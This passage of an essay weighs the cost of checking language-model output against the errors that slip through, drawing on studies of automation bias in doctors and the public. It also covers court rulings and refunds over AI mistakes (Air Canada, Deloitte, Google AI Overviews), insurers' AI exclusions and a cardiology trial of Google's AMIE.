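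If a check takes six seconds, as it might for a package name, the threshold falls to about 0.02%, so looking up package names is worthwhile at almost any realistic error rate. If a check takes an hour, the threshold rises to 10%. Checking can still be worthwhile for lawyers when fewer than 10% of their statements are wrong, because a false statement in a brief can do far more harm than the loss of ten hours' work.

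Lijo also shows that a worker who knows the true error rate should keep checking until the remaining chance of an error falls to the threshold. In the five-minute example, 0.85% of documents would go out with an error whether the model made errors in 2% of its drafts or in 20%. A better model would save the worker time but would not improve the finished documents until its own error rate fell below 0.85%. Making errors easier to find, for instance by linking each claim to a passage, would improve the documents. The exact result would change somewhat without Lijo's simplifying assumptions, such as at most one important error per draft.

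An employer can't safely assume that a model is below the threshold, either. To be 95% confident that the error rate is under 0.85%, the employer would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

### How often people notice the errors

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without checking it. Experiments with planted errors show how much people miss when they do review a model's work.

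One of these experiments tested 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave each doctor 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The summary by epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe. Only one doctor sent no replies containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

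People trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which doctors with such training diagnosed patients with optional help from a model. Some received error-free advice and others received advice with mistakes. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower in the second group, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk that covers the trial.

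Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, compared with working without the chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling when to ignore it.

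Even with such uncritical use, people would give more right answers with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for prescriptions.

In a later experiment, paying participants 20 cents per right answer and immediately telling them whether they were right raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost. Most jobs don't provide such quick feedback, and an error in a report may be discovered months later or never.

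Reviewers' speed and accuracy also depend on the material they are given. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Retrieved passages and model-written explanations both made checking faster than using the document alone, but the explanations also led people to trust the answers more and made them worse at spotting wrong ones. For more complicated questions, reading the whole document may still be more accurate.

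*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that, across published experiments, links to sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations could increase it. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak or mixed effects. Telling people which kinds of task the system tends to get wrong looked more promising, though few researchers have tested this. The standard disclaimer under a chat window is therefore probably one of the least useful safeguards, though it takes almost no effort to add.

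Reviewers also need enough time and knowledge. Participants interviewed for *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a small study of programming competitions, said they checked less when time was short and could not judge output on unfamiliar subjects. Errors may also be harder to catch in real work than in the experiments. In the test by Biro and colleagues, 22% of the drafts contained errors, and people who expect an error in only one draft in a hundred may pay less attention.

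### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Lijo compares two analysts who use a model to draft a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other approves the draft after six minutes. The second analyst saves another 28 minutes only by leaving the two errors for someone else to find, but a manager who measured only time would prefer that analyst.

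On GDPval, OpenAI's test based on professional tasks, the measured speed-up depends heavily on whether it includes the time experts spend reviewing and redoing a model's work. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo reports that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, a time saving of about 11% to 28%, once an expert reviewed each output and redid the failures. Newer models should fail less often, but on these figures review time would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never failed.

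METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Lijo reanalysed the same 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the average is calculated. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

People using a language model can also spend less time writing but more time checking. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a tool for writing reports on damaged medical devices. The tool halved writing time, doubled final review time, and reduced total time by 30%, but the comparison covered only three reports written with the tool and three without.

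Results for messages to patients are worse. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study that used 146,000 messages to compare AI drafts with doctors' own replies. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. C4TBH reports that editing them could take longer than writing a reply from scratch. The researchers apparently inferred this from the differences between the texts, not by timing doctors.

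*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found another source of wasted time in audit logs from a New York health system. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, and 75 professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts.

Lijo combines time and errors by dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an escaped error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks has a break-even point of 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, so it is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to fix. Few of the studies above measured both the time saved and the errors that got through, so most companies would have to collect these figures themselves.

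### Who pays when an error gets through

Errors often harm someone other than the person who skipped the check. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights, and Air Canada later refused the refund.

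The ruling in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (Two sums in the ruling are C$10 out, both in the airline's favour, so by the tribunal's own figures the damages should have been C$20 higher.)

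The Air Canada chatbot case is often cited as an example of hallucination, but the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model. Air Canada's argument from its contract terms also failed because it never produced them. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a clearly worded disclaimer could protect a company.

Deloitte's refund in Australia also depended on a contract. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. In August 2025 an academic noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist, including two books credited to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. For one court case, the report gave the citation of an unrelated migration case three times, and it contained a made-up quotation from the judgment.

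The department had agreed to Deloitte's use of AI to analyse computer code, but learned only later that staff had also used it to summarise the court case and complete citations. The final payment depended on the report meeting professional standards, so the department demanded A$97,587.11 back. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or roughly 22%. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. The academic and the department did much of the checking that the firm should have done before submitting the report.

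In June 2026 a German court ruled on a claim that, unlike those two cases, involved harm to someone who had never used the system. Google's AI Overviews had falsely connected two publishers with scams, and Google argued that users could follow the links and check. The court rejected this argument and treated the overviews as Google's own statements, according to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026). Kumari writes in *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?* that the judges reasoned the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every one. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026), so the law may still change.

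Much larger claims are pending. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google, alleging that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company. aicentral reports in *The coverage gap* that the company blames the overview for $25 million in lost sales in 2024.

### What insurance covers

A company's liability insurance may not cover a claim of this kind, though companies often assume it would. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, released optional clauses that exclude generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies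 in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have one in their policies.

The exclusions leave many losses covered. Jones Day's *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many traditional policies still apply to AI-related claims, but warns that terms could change at the next renewal. A refund like Deloitte's would more likely fall under professional liability insurance, if any policy covered it. Some insurers also sell cover specifically for AI. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a policy for claims by people harmed when an AI product performs badly, launched at Lloyd's of London in May 2025 through the start-up Armilla.

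Correlated errors explain part of the insurers' caution. Insurers can price independent losses because the total for a large group of customers is fairly predictable. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that a chatbot's bad answer may reach thousands of customers, rather than the one who receives an employee's bad email. A fault in a model that many companies use could also produce claims from all of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but that their real concern was a failure affecting many companies at once. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of policy.

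### The case for using models with checks

A fair test of a model compares its errors with the errors people would make without it. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, using records from 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from a Google system called AMIE and one without. Specialists then judged the assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE's help.

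Assessments made with AMIE contained clinically significant errors less often than those made without it (13.1% versus 24.3%) and were less often missing important content (17.8% versus 37.4%). The cardiologists reported a likely clinically significant hallucination by AMIE in 6.5% of cases, such as an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging reports. When a cardiologist questioned that finding, AMIE withdrew it.

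This is strong evidence that a system that hallucinates can still reduce total errors, but only nine doctors took part, they worked from past records, and they could report only the hallucinations they noticed. Several of the researchers work for Google. The doctors could check the output because they had the original test results and enough training to interpret them.

Organisations can make checking more reliable by making someone clearly responsible for it. In a university course with AI-generated study materials, the results in *Verified, not generated* (2026) favoured having a named tutor check the material before release over leaving students to check it. The paper recommends counting the time tutors spend checking as work and recording how long each check takes and what it changes, so that managers can see if tutors start to rush. Human review can greatly improve even very poor drafts.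 *For the record* cites a finding that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### The case for keeping models out of some uses

These results don't support giving the same output to people who can't judge it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what kind of care to seek. These participants did worse than the models alone and no better than people using their usual sources of information. So, at least with the models tested, the risk of false medical advice came without a measurable benefit.

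*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, supports small trials in which a clinician reviews and edits every draft before a patient sees it, but not systems that decide how urgently patients need care or give treatment advice without review. The results from Biro and colleagues suggest that allowing even supervised drafting may be too permissive if the clinician is in a hurry, since the doctors in that experiment left errors in drafts they had every opportunity to correct.

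There is also little reason to use a model where an exact answer already exists and is easy to display. Air Canada had a correct page about bereavement fares, and showing customers that page would have answered Moffatt's question without the risk of a summary contradicting it.

Keeping language models out of medicine can also do harm. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of Americans with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a dangerous thickening of the heart muscle, are undiagnosed, and more than half of US states have no specialist centre for it. If general cardiologists make fewer errors with AMIE than without it, a ban would leave some of those patients worse off. The AMIE trial supports giving the system to cardiologists, but it did not test patients using it on their own.
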